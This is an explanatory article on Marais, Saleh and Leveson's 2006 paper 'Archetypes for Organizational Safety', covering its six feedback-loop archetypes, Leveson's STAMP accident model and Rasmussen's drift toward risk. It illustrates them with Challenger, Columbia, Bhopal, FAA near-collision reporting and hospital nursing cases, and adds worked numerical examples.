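# "Archetypes for Organizational Safety" (Marais, Saleh and Leveson, 2006)

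## The paper, the feedback loops it uses and the theory of accidents behind it

*Archetypes for organizational safety*, by Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson, appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in August 2006 (volume 44, issue 7, pages 565–582). The paper is about how organizations that run hazardous technology, such as space agencies, airlines and chemical plants, grow less safe over the years without anyone intending it. The authors propose "an initial set of six" safety archetypes, which are recurring patterns of behaviour that often lead to accidents. They take their examples from NASA's manned space programme and from general industry.

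The idea rests on an observation Marais made in her MIT doctoral thesis, *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005), that the technical details of accidents usually differ but the behaviour of the organizations involved looks much the same across industries. NASA's two Space Shuttle losses are an example. Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals in a booster joint failed, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam struck it during launch. Although the engineering failures had little in common, both came after a period in which keeping to the launch schedule had become more and more important.

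Marais and colleagues see two uses for the archetypes. In accident analysis, an investigator starts from them to model how organizational factors contributed to a particular loss. In risk analysis, an organization uses them before anything has gone wrong to see how risk might arise. In both, the archetypes should help to explain why decisions about safety so often fail to work as intended, and how decisions that departments make independently can combine to create a danger that none of them foresaw.

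### Three versions and a list of six

The earliest version is a workshop paper, *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson. NASA's workshop programme, *IRIA2003* (2003), lists it for the morning of 16 September 2003 in Williamsburg, Virginia. Marais, Leveson and their colleagues had been modelling the *E. coli* outbreak in Walkerton, a Canadian town with a contaminated water supply, and had spent a great deal of time working out which variables mattered and how they were connected. They wanted ready-made patterns that would give the next modeller a head start. The workshop paper has five, which Marais and Leveson describe as flaws in an organization's safety culture.

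Marais's thesis followed in 2005 and was broader. It lists ten archetypes under four headings, then adds five that she built specifically for NASA. The new archetypes include a "vicious cycle of bureaucracy" and a pattern in which organizations swing between too much caution and too little. The thesis also gives a general account of why organizations trade safety for performance, which the workshop paper lacked.

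For the journal article Saleh joined as an author and the set came down to six. The article's abstract gives the number without the names. The names come from a column for safety professionals by Leemann (2009), in *SYSTEMS THINKING*, which cites the article and gives eight labels. Two of the eight, complacency and badly designed reporting schemes, are only variants of a larger archetype in the workshop paper. Folding them back in leaves six:

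1. Stagnant safety practices in the face of technological advances: technology changes faster than people's understanding of its risks.
2. Decreasing safety consciousness: a run of few incidents dulls awareness of danger.
3. Eroding safety goals, including complacency: targets and oversight slip under pressure.
4. Unintended side effects of safety fixes: a remedy sets off reactions that bring the problem back.
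5. Fixing symptoms rather than root causes: a quick repair removes the pressure to find a lasting one.
6. The vicious cycle of bureaucracy: an organization's rules and procedures feed their own growth.

This list is a reconstruction. The count is certain and Leemann's column supports the labels, but the grouping is an inference. The reference lists support the sixth entry, since the journal article cites Michael Masuch's "Vicious circles in organizations" and two other works on bureaucracy, none of which the workshop paper cites. Reporting schemes are harder to place because the workshop paper puts them under eroding safety, while the thesis and Leemann put them with side effects.

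### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and delays

The paper describes all the archetypes in the vocabulary of system dynamics, a method of explaining how a system behaves over time in terms of its feedback loops, accumulations and delays. It draws them as causal loop diagrams, in which an arrow with a plus sign joins two variables that move in the same direction and an arrow with a minus sign joins two that move in opposite directions. The signs don't indicate whether an effect is good or bad, so an arrow from cost-cutting to accidents can have a plus.

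In a reinforcing loop, marked R, a change amplifies itself because more of one variable produces more of a second, which produces more of the first. Left alone, both grow exponentially, doubling in a fixed time. Marais, Saleh and Leveson warn that the early growth is slow enough to escape notice, and by the time it is obvious it may be too late to control. The same loop can run downward, with each decline causing the next.

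In a balancing loop, marked B, someone compares the current value of a variable with a desired value and acts to close the gap, in proportion to its size. Progress is quick at first and then slows, because the action gets smaller as the gap does. If each month's effort removes half of the remaining gap, a backlog of 100 overdue inspections falls to 50, then 25, then about 12. In a diagram, a loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and one with an even number (or none) is reinforcing.

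The third building block is the delay, which the authors draw as a double line across an arrow. Their example is a helmsman steering a ship down a narrow channel. The ship veers toward one side and the helmsman turns the rudder, but because of the ship's inertia, nothing happens at first. Under stress, even an experienced helmsman may think the rudder has had no effect and turn it further. The ship then responds to both corrections and heads for the opposite bank. If the helmsman keeps overcorrecting, the ship swings from side to side and may run aground.

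Marais and Leveson give no equations, but a very simple one captures the helmsman's trouble. Let *e* be the distance from the middle of the channel, and let the correction at each moment be proportional to what that distance was *d* minutes ago:

*de/dt* = −*k* · *e*(*t* − *d*)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. The ship's behaviour depends on the product *k* · *d*. Below 1/e (about 0.37, where e is the mathematical constant), the ship returns smoothly to the middle. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots but settles. Above π/2, each swing is wider than the last. So a helmsman who faces a one-minute delay and steers twice as hard because the ship hasn't responded yet can make a stable ship unstable.

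Delays also affect safety by hiding causes, and this second effect matters more for the archetypes. If a company halves its inspections and the accident rate stays flat for three years, the people who made the cut have good reason to think it was harmless.

### The general archetypes

A system archetype is a small combination of these loops that turns up in many settings and produces a recognisable course of events. Peter Senge made the idea popular with managers in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). The workshop paper cites Senge on how useful archetypes are for illustrating counter-intuitive behaviour. He is not among the journal article's 27 references, which include William Braun's *The System Archetypes* (2002) and a 2003 article by Eric Wolstenholme, who tried to reduce the growing collection of archetypes to a core set. Marais also names Masuch, Danny Miller and Peter Friesen as describing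 archetypes in organizational behaviour research.

Marais and Leveson do not say which general archetype each of theirs descends from. For most of them the loops make it fairly plain.

| General archetype | How the loops work | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to growth | A reinforcing loop drives growth until a balancing loop, tied to some constraint, slows or reverses it | Stagnant safety practices; decreasing safety consciousness |
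| Eroding goals | Two balancing loops close the same gap, one by improving the situation and the other by lowering the goal | Eroding safety goals |
| Fixes that fail | A balancing loop relieves the problem, and after a delay a reinforcing loop of side effects brings it back | Unintended side effects of safety fixes |
| Shifting the burden | A quick remedy and a lasting one compete as two balancing loops, while side effects of the quick one make the lasting one less likely | Fixing symptoms rather than root causes |

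The safety archetypes match the general ones most closely in the last two rows, where the diagrams are the same except for new labels. The match is loosest for stagnant practices. Growth stops in a textbook case of limits to growth, but in Marais and Leveson's account performance keeps rising and safety declines as a result.

"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" borrows its feedback loops and mostly adds the variables in them, the cases that fit them and the places to intervene. Several of the diagrams have an extra link for the remedy. The complacency diagram, for instance, has a loop in which the organization sets its level of oversight by monitoring risk directly instead of waiting for accidents.

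### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

The archetypes also depend on a theory of what an accident is. Leveson set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (*Safety Science*, 2004) and called it STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She criticized the habit of explaining an accident as a chain of events in which, for example, a part breaks, an operator errs and an explosion follows.

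Psych Safety's summary of Leveson's paper gives three objections to chain models of accidents. First, investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain backward, and they usually choose a convenient point. Second, a chain is good for describing component failures but bad for describing accidents in which every component worked as designed and the problem was how they interacted. Third, software, management decisions and the way people adapt their work don't fit naturally into a chain. Marais adds that chain models cannot incorporate feedback. A chain runs one way, so it cannot represent an effect that alters its own cause, and every archetype consists of such effects.

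STAMP uses the safety constraint as its basic concept, where earlier accident models used the event. A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. Constraints are enforced by the safety control structure, a hierarchy that runs from regulators through company management to operators and machines. Each level issues instructions and limits to the level below and receives feedback from it. Each controller, human or automatic, also works from a model of the process, which describes the system's current state and how it will respond. An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint, perhaps because nobody imposed it, feedback was missing, or a controller's model no longer matched the actual process.

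The Challenger accident shows how STAMP differs from a chain-of-events model. In a chain of events, cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings, the O-rings failed to seal, and the vehicle was lost. But as Marais points out, everyone knew that rubber loses its elasticity in the cold. In STAMP's terms, the constraint was something like "do not launch when the seals may be too cold to work", and the analyst must explain why a large organization full of people who understood rubber did not enforce it. Part of Marais's explanation concerns the controllers' models. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the O-rings because analyses had shown that the joint's backup seal was not always reliable. Many engineers went on believing in the backup anyway, and managers had already concluded that the O-rings posed no risk to flight. A chain-of-events model has no place for the engineers' belief, which had been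 out of date for three years by the time of the launch.

An analyst using the theory has to map an entire control structure before learning much from it. Shire, Jun and Robinson note in their review of the field, *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, that this takes a lot of accurate data. They also pass on the criticism, directly relevant to the archetypes, that a diagram of a control structure is a snapshot with no timeline. It can show that oversight was weak on the day of the accident, but not how it became weak.

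### Migration toward higher risk

"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" takes the missing timeline from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. In a 1997 article he argued that organizations under pressure to save money and effort move gradually toward the boundary of safe operation. People in different departments, at different times, each make a sensible local improvement, and together these changes create the conditions for an accident without anyone having decided to be unsafe. Marais and Leveson cite the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge as an example. Shire and colleagues add that the people responsible for scheduling, vessel design, harbour design, cargo and passengers did not see how their decisions affected one another.

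"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" uses Bhopal as its main example. In December 1984, a Union Carbide chemical plant in that Indian city released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. The paper reports at least 2,000 deaths, 10,000 permanent disabilities and 200,000 injuries. The Indian government blamed human error, specifically poor maintenance. The paper argues that this explanation is far from complete, because the plant had been moving for years toward a state in which almost any change in usual behaviour could set off an accident, and something else would probably have caused one without the maintenance error.

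That is a strong claim, and neither the workshop paper nor the thesis traces the plant's decline year by year. Both describe the drift in a sentence or two and rely on earlier literature. Hindsight is also a danger, and Shire and colleagues find this weakness in Rasmussen's framework generally. After a plant explodes, every past cost cut looks like a step toward the explosion. Bhopal illustrates migration clearly, but as presented, it is not much of a test of the idea.

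Marais attributes the mostly one-way movement to a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, an idea she takes from Erik Hollnagel's work on individuals and applies to whole organizations. Thoroughness here means how many kinds of safety activity an organization carries out and how often. The cost of an inspection appears in this quarter's accounts, but its benefit is an accident that does not happen, perhaps ten years from now, which nobody can point to. So when a manager skips the inspection, output rises at once and nothing visible gets worse. Accidents and regulators do counter this movement, but memories of an accident fade, and a regulator's pressure can fade between inspections.

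Marais draws the limit as a curve, the performance-safety barrier, which shows the most thoroughness an organization can combine with a given level of efficiency. An organization can move along the curve by giving up thoroughness for output, or the curve itself can move inward because the budget has shrunk or the system has changed. In the second case, managers may fall below the minimum that safety requires without changing any of their targets, because they held output steady with less money. Marais concedes that an organization's position on the diagram is a theoretical construct, since the level of safety may be hard to measure. She is more confident that the conflict disappears in the long run, when investment in safety pays for itself. Whether it does depends on what accidents cost and how likely they are, and her chapter does not calculate this.

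STAMP describes the control structure that keeps a system safe, and Rasmussen observed that systems drift toward danger. The archetypes connect the two theories by describing particular ways in which the control structure weakens over time and allows the drift. When complacency leads to cuts in oversight, fewer people enforce the safety constraints, and because accidents take time to return, managers mistakenly believe that the risk is low. When a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, it cuts off its own feedback. But the archetypes are causal loop diagrams, which show the direction of each effect and not its size, so an analyst can use them to tell which way safety is likely to move but not how quickly.

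## How safety declines while an organization succeeds

The decline in safety is hard to notice because the figures that managers watch look fine throughout. Safety practices stagnate while the technology performs better every year, safety consciousness decreases while incidents are rare, and safety goals erode while the gap between the goal and actual safety closes.

### Technology that outruns the understanding of its risks

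In the archetype of stagnant safety practices, a new technology improves performance, which encourages the organization to adopt more new technology in a reinforcing loop. Marais, Saleh and Leveson add two balancing loops. In one, focusing on performance draws attention away from safety. In the other, people's understanding of the new risks falls further behind as change speeds up. These loops can balance the first only if the loss of safety eventually slows the technology down. They don't explain how that happens, but an accident would do it, as when NASA cancelled all launches after each Shuttle loss.

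People don't notice the decline because performance gains are visible immediately, while gaps in their understanding of the system become apparent only under conditions nobody considered. The system may run for years without encountering those conditions. Software is the main worry because, according to Marais and Leveson, it is "alarmingly easy" to write programs whose behaviour nobody can predict in all circumstances.

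"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators believe that the lander crashed because its software registered a spurious signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines early. In STAMP's terms, the software was a controller with a wrong model of the process it controlled, the lander's descent.

The case shows that the engineers' understanding fell short, but not that earlier successes had made the shortfall grow, as the loop requires. Marais gives no such history. She also writes that engineers could have foreseen this kind of behaviour but failed to detect it. If so, poor checking explains the loss at least as well as technology that had advanced beyond anyone's understanding. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, a review of the safety literature, give a better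 reason to expect understanding to lag. Engineers can understand and certify a deep-sea oil rig in isolation, but once it is in use, its connections with other systems multiply and no one sees all of them.

Marais and Leveson recommend spending more on understanding new technologies and developing tools for analysing complex systems. Marais's thesis also includes a stricter rule, which is to apply a new technology only when its risks are understood. If Dekker and Pitzer are right, that rule is hard to follow because some risks don't exist until the technology is in use.

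### Fewer incidents and less awareness

In the "decreasing safety consciousness" archetype, a company starts a safety programme to reduce incidents (near misses, breakdowns and unscheduled downtime). Incidents fall, safety improves, and the success encourages the company to push harder, creating a reinforcing loop. But people also learn about the state of the system from incidents. With fewer incidents, operators and managers lose situational awareness, and this balancing loop eventually reduces safety. A low incident count looks the same whether the system is safe or people have stopped learning about it, so Marais's diagram has separate variables for perceived and actual safety, where the workshop version had only one.

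The argument comes from René Amalberti, a French researcher on human error. It applies only to what he calls ultra-safe systems, which have less than one disaster per ten million events. Marais, Saleh and Leveson give commercial air travel as an example. In less safe systems, Amalberti accepts the common-sense view that fewer errors and breakdowns mean more safety.

He argues that an ultra-safe system with a given set of safety measures has a maximum level of safety, which refining those measures cannot raise. Near that maximum, further refinement does harm. People control their own performance partly by noticing small errors, so if the organization removes those errors, people become less able to adapt when something unusual happens. When a system appears very safe, managers are also tempted to move money from safety into performance, which creates new risks. To make the system safer than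 this maximum, the organization has to add new kinds of safety measures instead of perfecting the old ones.

Marais and Leveson conclude that an organization may have to tolerate some errors, incidents, breakdowns "and even accidents" to protect itself against disastrous ones. Marais repeats this conclusion in her thesis.

That goes too far. If the trouble with having few incidents is lost information, the organization may be able to get that information without the harm. Marais suggests a milder remedy, which the workshop paper doesn't include, of gradually lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident as incidents become rare. For example, an airline that investigated only aircraft passing within 100 metres of each other could start investigating those passing within 500. The investigations would continue to uncover causes and make employees think about how their own work affects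 safety, and the organization would not forget how to investigate.

Norwegian railway management tried something similar by strongly encouraging staff to report incidents. Reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, while serious accidents remained rare. Elvik and Voll (2014) discuss this increase in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, which takes up Amalberti's question using fifty years of accident data. They can't tell whether staff had become more alert, hazards had become more common, or staff were reporting incidents they previously would not have reported.

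They also worry that, with about 500 reported incidents for every accident, follow-up may become cursory. Trains passed stop signals almost 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty or had changed too late, and none of the thousands of cases since 2000 led to a collision. Some drivers had come to rely on the automatic brakes to stop them. So people on a railway can grow less careful even when they have plenty of incidents to learn from. The result is also hard to measure. Norway had two major train accidents in fifty years, and whether a given decade includes one is largely a matter of chance. Amalberti's claim is therefore hardest to test in the systems it is about.

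Dekker and Pitzer cite evidence that looks much stronger. In Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, the correlation between incident rates and fatalities was −0.82, so fewer incidents went with more deaths. Another study found that passengers are more likely to die on airlines that report fewer incidents.

The correlation is based on reported incidents, so it may support the archetype less than it first appears to. Dekker and Pitzer argue that bonuses and contracts tied to low numbers lead people to hide incidents. If hiding explains the correlation, the deadliest workplaces had plenty of incidents, and their managers needed to hear about them. Dekker and Pitzer's other explanation, that years of low numbers give managers a sense of invulnerability, is closer to the archetype. Neither explanation is a reason to tolerate accidents. Dekker and Pitzer advise organizations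 to keep discussing risk when everything looks safe and to give someone the authority to challenge accepted judgments about it, which an organization can do without having any incidents.

### Challenger's second O-ring

"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" illustrates this archetype with cases about redundancy, the practice of fitting a backup in case a part fails. Redundancy can make a system less safe. Designers who trust the backup have less reason to look for design errors, and the backup may hide those errors until a catastrophe occurs. The extra parts also make the system more complex, and so harder to test and maintain.

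The example in the Marais and Leveson version is an Air Force system with two relief valves to prevent excess pressure. The operator was supposed to open the second valve if the first one failed. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, it stayed shut, but the indicator lights came on because they showed only that power had reached the valve. Believing the first valve was open, the operator left the second one closed, and there was an explosion. The engineers had been so confident in having two valves that they hadn't examined the wiring.

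Marais's thesis uses Challenger instead. The backup was the second O-ring in each joint between booster segments. Many engineers still trusted this ring after NASA's 1982 reclassification, although tests had shown that rising pressure after ignition bent the joint's metal parts away from each other. Above about 40 percent of the maximum expected pressure, the second ring might not seal. Marais argues that misplaced confidence in it helped persuade managers that the Shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch.

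Testimony to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, partly supports her. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recalled saying on the eve of the launch that the second ring was in position to seal if gas got past the first. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, testified that he had assumed only one working seal when he argued for launching. Confidence in the backup was therefore only part of the argument.

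Challenger is a poor example of decreasing safety consciousness. In the archetype, awareness fades because incidents become rare, but O-ring incidents were becoming more common. The Rogers Commission counted only one O-ring incident in the joints between booster segments during the first nine Shuttle flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had at least one. NASA had the data, but nobody analysed the trend. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance said afterwards that the trend "just jumps off the page at you" when you look at it properly.

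The Shuttle was also far from ultra-safe. It lost a crew on its twenty-fifth flight, while Amalberti's limit for an ultra-safe system is one disaster in ten million events. By his own reasoning, NASA should have been eliminating every incident it could.

### Two ways to close a safety gap

In the "eroding safety goals" archetype, two competing balancing loops close the gap between the safety goal and actual safety. One improves safety, which costs money and takes time. The other lowers the goal, which shrinks the gap at once and so reduces the effort put into improving safety. These changes are usually too gradual to notice. "Archetypes for Organizational Safety" says that people see how far the goal has moved only after an accident, if at all.

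A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not the authors' own, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a plant's safety *S* is 60 on some scale and its goal *G* is 100. Safety rises toward the goal with a time constant of four years, meaning that at its current speed it would close the current gap in four years. Meanwhile the goal falls toward actual safety with a time constant of *T* years:

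*dS/dt* = (*G* − *S*)/4

*dG/dt* = −(*G* − *S*)/*T*

For every point that safety rises, the goal falls by 4/*T* points. The starting gap is 40, so they meet at:

60 + 40 · *T*/(*T* + 4)

| Time constant of the falling goal | Gap after one year | Where safety and the goal meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 68 |
| 4 years | 24 | 80 |
| 12 years | 29 | 90 |
| Goal fixed | 31 | 100 |

After a year, the plant whose goal falls fastest has closed almost three-quarters of its gap, while the plant with the fixed goal has closed less than a quarter. If head office judges managers by the size of the gap, it will reward the manager whose plant ends up least safe.

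This is why Marais and Leveson recommend absolute goals anchored to a standard set outside the organization, such as the minimum safety standards that governments impose on nuclear power. Deadlines need anchoring too, because an organization that keeps its goal but postpones the date every year has in effect lowered the goal. Marais adds that an outside standard works only if the organization sticks to it, willingly or because inspections and penalties force it to.

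"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" discusses the O-rings under redundancy, but they are a better example of an eroding goal. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. By March 1984, engineers had calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. They concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying.

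Then in April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, though engineers had predicted a maximum of 0.070 for that joint. This time Marshall did impose a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had responded to damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable".

### Complacency and the "Silent Safety Program"

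In the calculation above, safety stops rising too soon but never falls. It can fall only if something weakens the existing protection, and in the complacency variant the protection's own success does this.

When accidents are frequent, managers and regulators respond with close oversight, and accidents become so rare that people stop believing they can happen. Oversight now seems harsh and needlessly expensive, so when budgets are tight the organization cuts training, certification and inspections. Risk rises, but people don't notice because accidents take time to return. In her thesis, Marais adds a reinforcing loop in which repairs after an accident make people feel safe again, which encourages them to relax oversight further.

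"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" illustrates this decline with NASA's history between two disasters. After a launch-pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA set up one of the best safety programmes of the time. Nineteen years later, the Rogers Commission investigated the Challenger disaster and titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had listened to many hours of testimony before they realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

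The commission's account of the years between matches the complacency diagram closely. NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and then reduced or reorganized several of its safety offices, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less safety work. In 1983 it stopped requiring project offices to report most safety problems and trends to the Shuttle programme's managers. The director of safety at NASA's Johnson Space Center had proposed this change, and later explained that the old requirements were not productive for the operational phase. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 had already stopped functioning. One of the chief engineer's 20 staff at headquarters spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of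 flights grew.

The Shuttle doesn't fit the archetype perfectly, because complacency is supposed to follow a long run of safe operation and the Shuttle had flown only four times. The commission called it "a totally new system with little or no history." NASA's crowded flight schedule probably gave managers a strong reason to regard the Shuttle as routine before its record justified that.

The remedy in the complacency diagram is to monitor risk directly, which requires a measure that gets worse before accidents happen. Marais, Saleh and Leveson advise following the measure's long-term trend, not its short-term fluctuations. NASA had such a measure in O-ring damage, which was increasing while the agency was cutting its safety staff.

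### The safety office NASA created after Challenger

In the other variant of eroding goals, called disappointing safety programmes, managers under budget and schedule pressure are tempted to scale down a programme's goals before it has shown results. They may even present the smaller programme as an improvement. After several rounds, the organization gets used to setting lax goals, which makes the next reduction easier.

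After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters office for safety, reliability, maintainability and quality assurance, headed by an associate administrator so that safety problems would reach the top of the agency. NASA presented this as one of its most important improvements. Marais judges that the change failed over the long term, and cites the loss of Columbia as evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, very different from the silent one of 1986, but found "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program."

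According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, the NASA headquarters office responsible for safety never had the authority to enforce it. Project managers bought as much work from the safety organization as they wanted and could afford. NASA's safety standards were not mandatory, and each programme could adapt them as it liked. The people under pressure to launch on time therefore also controlled the safety goal, so it was not anchored to anything outside their control.

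A panel that NASA set up in 1981 to review hazards lost its independence in small steps. Its chair and members originally came from the safety organizations. The Shuttle programme first asked for some of its own people to advise the panel. After a few years these advisers became members, and eventually they began to lead it. By 2000 the programme office was in charge of the panel, and the office's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. The panel could also no longer review problems considered familiar, including the loss of foam during launch.

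The Kraft report, a 1995 outside review of how NASA ran the Shuttle, added to this pressure. It described the Shuttle as about as safe as current technology could make it and recommended reducing the safety organization. It also dismissed people who raised safety concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy".

Liu and Triantis reproduce this kind of fading with a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In the simulation, attention to safety jumps after a serious error and then fades, and the organization's knowledge declines with it. The safety threshold the organization sets has a lasting effect on its performance. But Liu and Triantis built the model from existing theories, without new data, so it can't confirm that NASA declined for these reasons.

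Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld leave open whether the reforms after Challenger never worked or worked for a time and then decayed. The difference matters for the archetype, which predicts decay. The review panel did decay, and a rule from outside NASA about who could sit on it might have prevented that. The headquarters office was weak from the beginning, so a stricter standard would have done little good there without someone who had the power to stop a launch.

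## How attempts to improve safety can make it worse

In the declines described so far, managers overlooked a danger or gave up on a goal. The remaining archetypes start with managers who have noticed a safety problem and are trying to solve it.

### Discipline, procedures and breakdowns

In the "unintended side effects" archetype, a safety fix works at first, but after a delay people react to it in ways that bring the problem back. Managers respond by applying the same fix more strongly, which completes a reinforcing loop.

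Marais, Saleh and Leveson give the example of a plant where equipment breaks down more and more often. Managers blame poor maintenance. They discipline workers, write more detailed procedures and check more closely that people follow them. This can work for a while, since a detailed procedure can reduce errors in a particular task. But workers who expect punishment hide problems, so managers have less information for diagnosing the next breakdown. The new procedures also make the work slower and more complicated, and workers see them as a sign of mistrust. Some lose motivation, and skilled workers may leave for more interesting jobs. Others follow the procedures blindly or out of spite, even where the procedures are wrong. Breakdowns increase again, and managers who still blame maintenance respond with more discipline, procedures and checks.

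A simple calculation, which is not in either version of the paper, shows why the delay is such a problem. Suppose the plant would have 100 breakdowns a year without any discipline. Managers impose one unit of discipline for each breakdown. Each unit prevents one breakdown in the same year but causes *b* more the next year, because of faults that workers have hidden. If *P*(*t*) is the number of breakdowns in year *t*, then:

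*P*(*t*) = 100 − *P*(*t*) + *b* · *P*(*t* − 1)

so *P*(*t*) = (100 + *b* · *P*(*t* − 1))/2

| Later breakdowns per unit of discipline (*b*) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 63 | 66 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 88 | 116 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 113 | 191 | Grows without limit |

Breakdowns halve in the first year in every case, so managers can't tell from that year's figures whether they have helped. Discipline is worth having despite its side effects when *b* is 0.5, but when *b* is 1.5 the plant ends up with twice as many breakdowns as if managers had done nothing. The causal loop diagram is the same in all three cases, so an analyst who finds this archetype in a plant still has to find out how large the side effects are before advising managers to drop the fix.

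Marais and Leveson recommend identifying the fundamental problem and designing a suitable solution, which they admit is often difficult. In her thesis, Marais makes the more practical suggestion of involving employees in drawing the causal loop diagrams. Employees may know things about the problem that managers don't, and they are more likely to support a solution they helped to find.

### Pilots' reports of near-collisions

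In "Archetypes for Organizational Safety", the evidence that punishment makes people hide problems comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, once gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions. According to the paper, which cites the researcher Michal Tamuz, the number of reports tripled, then fell six-fold when the agency withdrew the immunity. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 100 reports would have become 300 and then 50.

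A change in FAA enforcement policy explains the rise. According to the agency's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), a circular on the policy, many incidents had gone unreported before 1968 because people feared enforcement action. From January 1968 the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near-collision reported to it, even if the report revealed a violation. It later extended the promise to the end of 1971.

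The fall is more puzzling because reports dropped to half their original number. If withdrawing immunity had only restored the old fear, reports should have returned to about 100. Pilots may have trusted the FAA less after it took back its promise than before it made one, which would fit the distrust loop in the plant diagram. But there may also have been fewer near-collisions to report, since by late 1969 the FAA had begun acting on its 1968 findings to reduce the danger. The count also depends on pilots' judgement because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety*, the FAA accepts a report as a near miss if the pilot believes it was one, whatever the actual distance.

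A regulator can rely less on people's willingness to report incidents by recording them automatically. In 2012 the number of recorded incidents of aircraft flying too close together in US airspace doubled to 4,394. The FAA attributed the increase to a new system that automatically records every violation of its separation rules (Bellamy, 2013). It had previously relied on controllers and pilots to report violations. If the FAA's explanation is right, about half of the incidents had been missing from its records. But a recording doesn't show why two aircraft came too close, so the regulator still needs people who are willing to talk about what happened.

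### Quick fixes and lasting solutions

In the archetype of fixing symptoms rather than root causes, a quick fix removes the visible sign of a problem and the pressure to find a lasting solution. It may also make the underlying problem harder to see. For instance, a driver who unconsciously corrects for misaligned steering may never notice that the car needs repair.

"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" calls this a special case of unintended side effects. The side effect of discipline at the plant is further breakdowns. Correcting the steering doesn't change the wheels, but its side effect is that the driver doesn't take the car to a garage.

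Accident investigations can produce quick fixes too. If an aircraft's rudder fails because of poor maintenance, investigators may recommend better procedures for maintaining rudders. But the maintenance may have been poor because managers were pressing the crew to work faster, and that pressure could just as easily cause another part of the aircraft to fail.

John Carroll, an MIT management professor, and his colleagues studied investigations at nuclear plants, which spent heavily on teams that examined serious incidents and troubling trends. According to Marais and Leveson, the teams tended to concentrate on a few immediate causes, usually technical faults or human error. These had obvious solutions that were easy to carry out and acceptable to powerful people, and the teams made little effort to look deeper. The findings are good evidence that organizations prefer quick fixes, but weaker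 evidence for the rest of the archetype, because Marais and Leveson don't show that the quick fixes made a lasting solution less likely.

A study of hospital nurses by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson comes closer. Marais uses it in her thesis but not in the workshop paper. When equipment was missing or something else stopped them from finishing a task, nurses usually solved the problem themselves and moved on. They often knew that the problem was recurring and serious, but they had little time and were reluctant to raise it with higher-status staff such as doctors. In Tucker and Edmondson's causal model, two reinforcing loops sustain this behavior. In one, solving a problem alone is satisfying, which encourages nurses to do it again. In the other, recurring problems exhaust nurses, leaving them less energy to deal with the causes.

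The vigilance and independence that hospitals value in nurses contribute to the problem because they make nurses good at coping without help. Hospitals that want to empower their staff often withdraw managers from daily work, so the people with the authority to change the system don't hear what is wrong with it. Marais, Saleh and Leveson recommend that managers support nurses who look for causes, make it safe for them to speak up, and respond when they do.

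She also says that where quick fixes may undermine a lasting solution, the organization must stop using them before it applies that solution. This advice, which is also in the workshop paper, is harder to accept because in a hospital it could mean leaving a patient without equipment to draw attention to a supply problem. It would be better for the nurse to borrow the equipment and report that it was missing.

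### What counts as a root cause

The phrase "root causes" is surprising in a paper that Leveson co-wrote, given her 2004 criticism of chain-of-events models. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, she writes, "There is no such thing as a root cause." In standard safety engineering, as she describes it, a root cause is the event at the start of such a chain.

In one example, a nurse did not give a patient a required medicine before surgery. A traditional analysis would call this omission the root cause. But the nurse had never given the medicine in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse that it required the medicine. The doctor and nurse didn't discuss the medicine when they talked before surgery, the electronic record didn't show who was responsible for it, and the hospital had no procedure for checking. Everyone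 thought someone else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators examined it with Leveson's methods.

Telling the nurse to be more careful would have been the kind of quick fix that "Archetypes for Organizational Safety" criticizes, so Leveson's later paper agrees with its advice even though it rejects the term "root cause". "Archetypes for Organizational Safety" doesn't use the term to mean a first event. It recommends root cause analysis as a way of addressing "underlying systemic causal factors", and in the rudder example the deeper problem is management pressure. On this reading, the two papers don't contradict each other.

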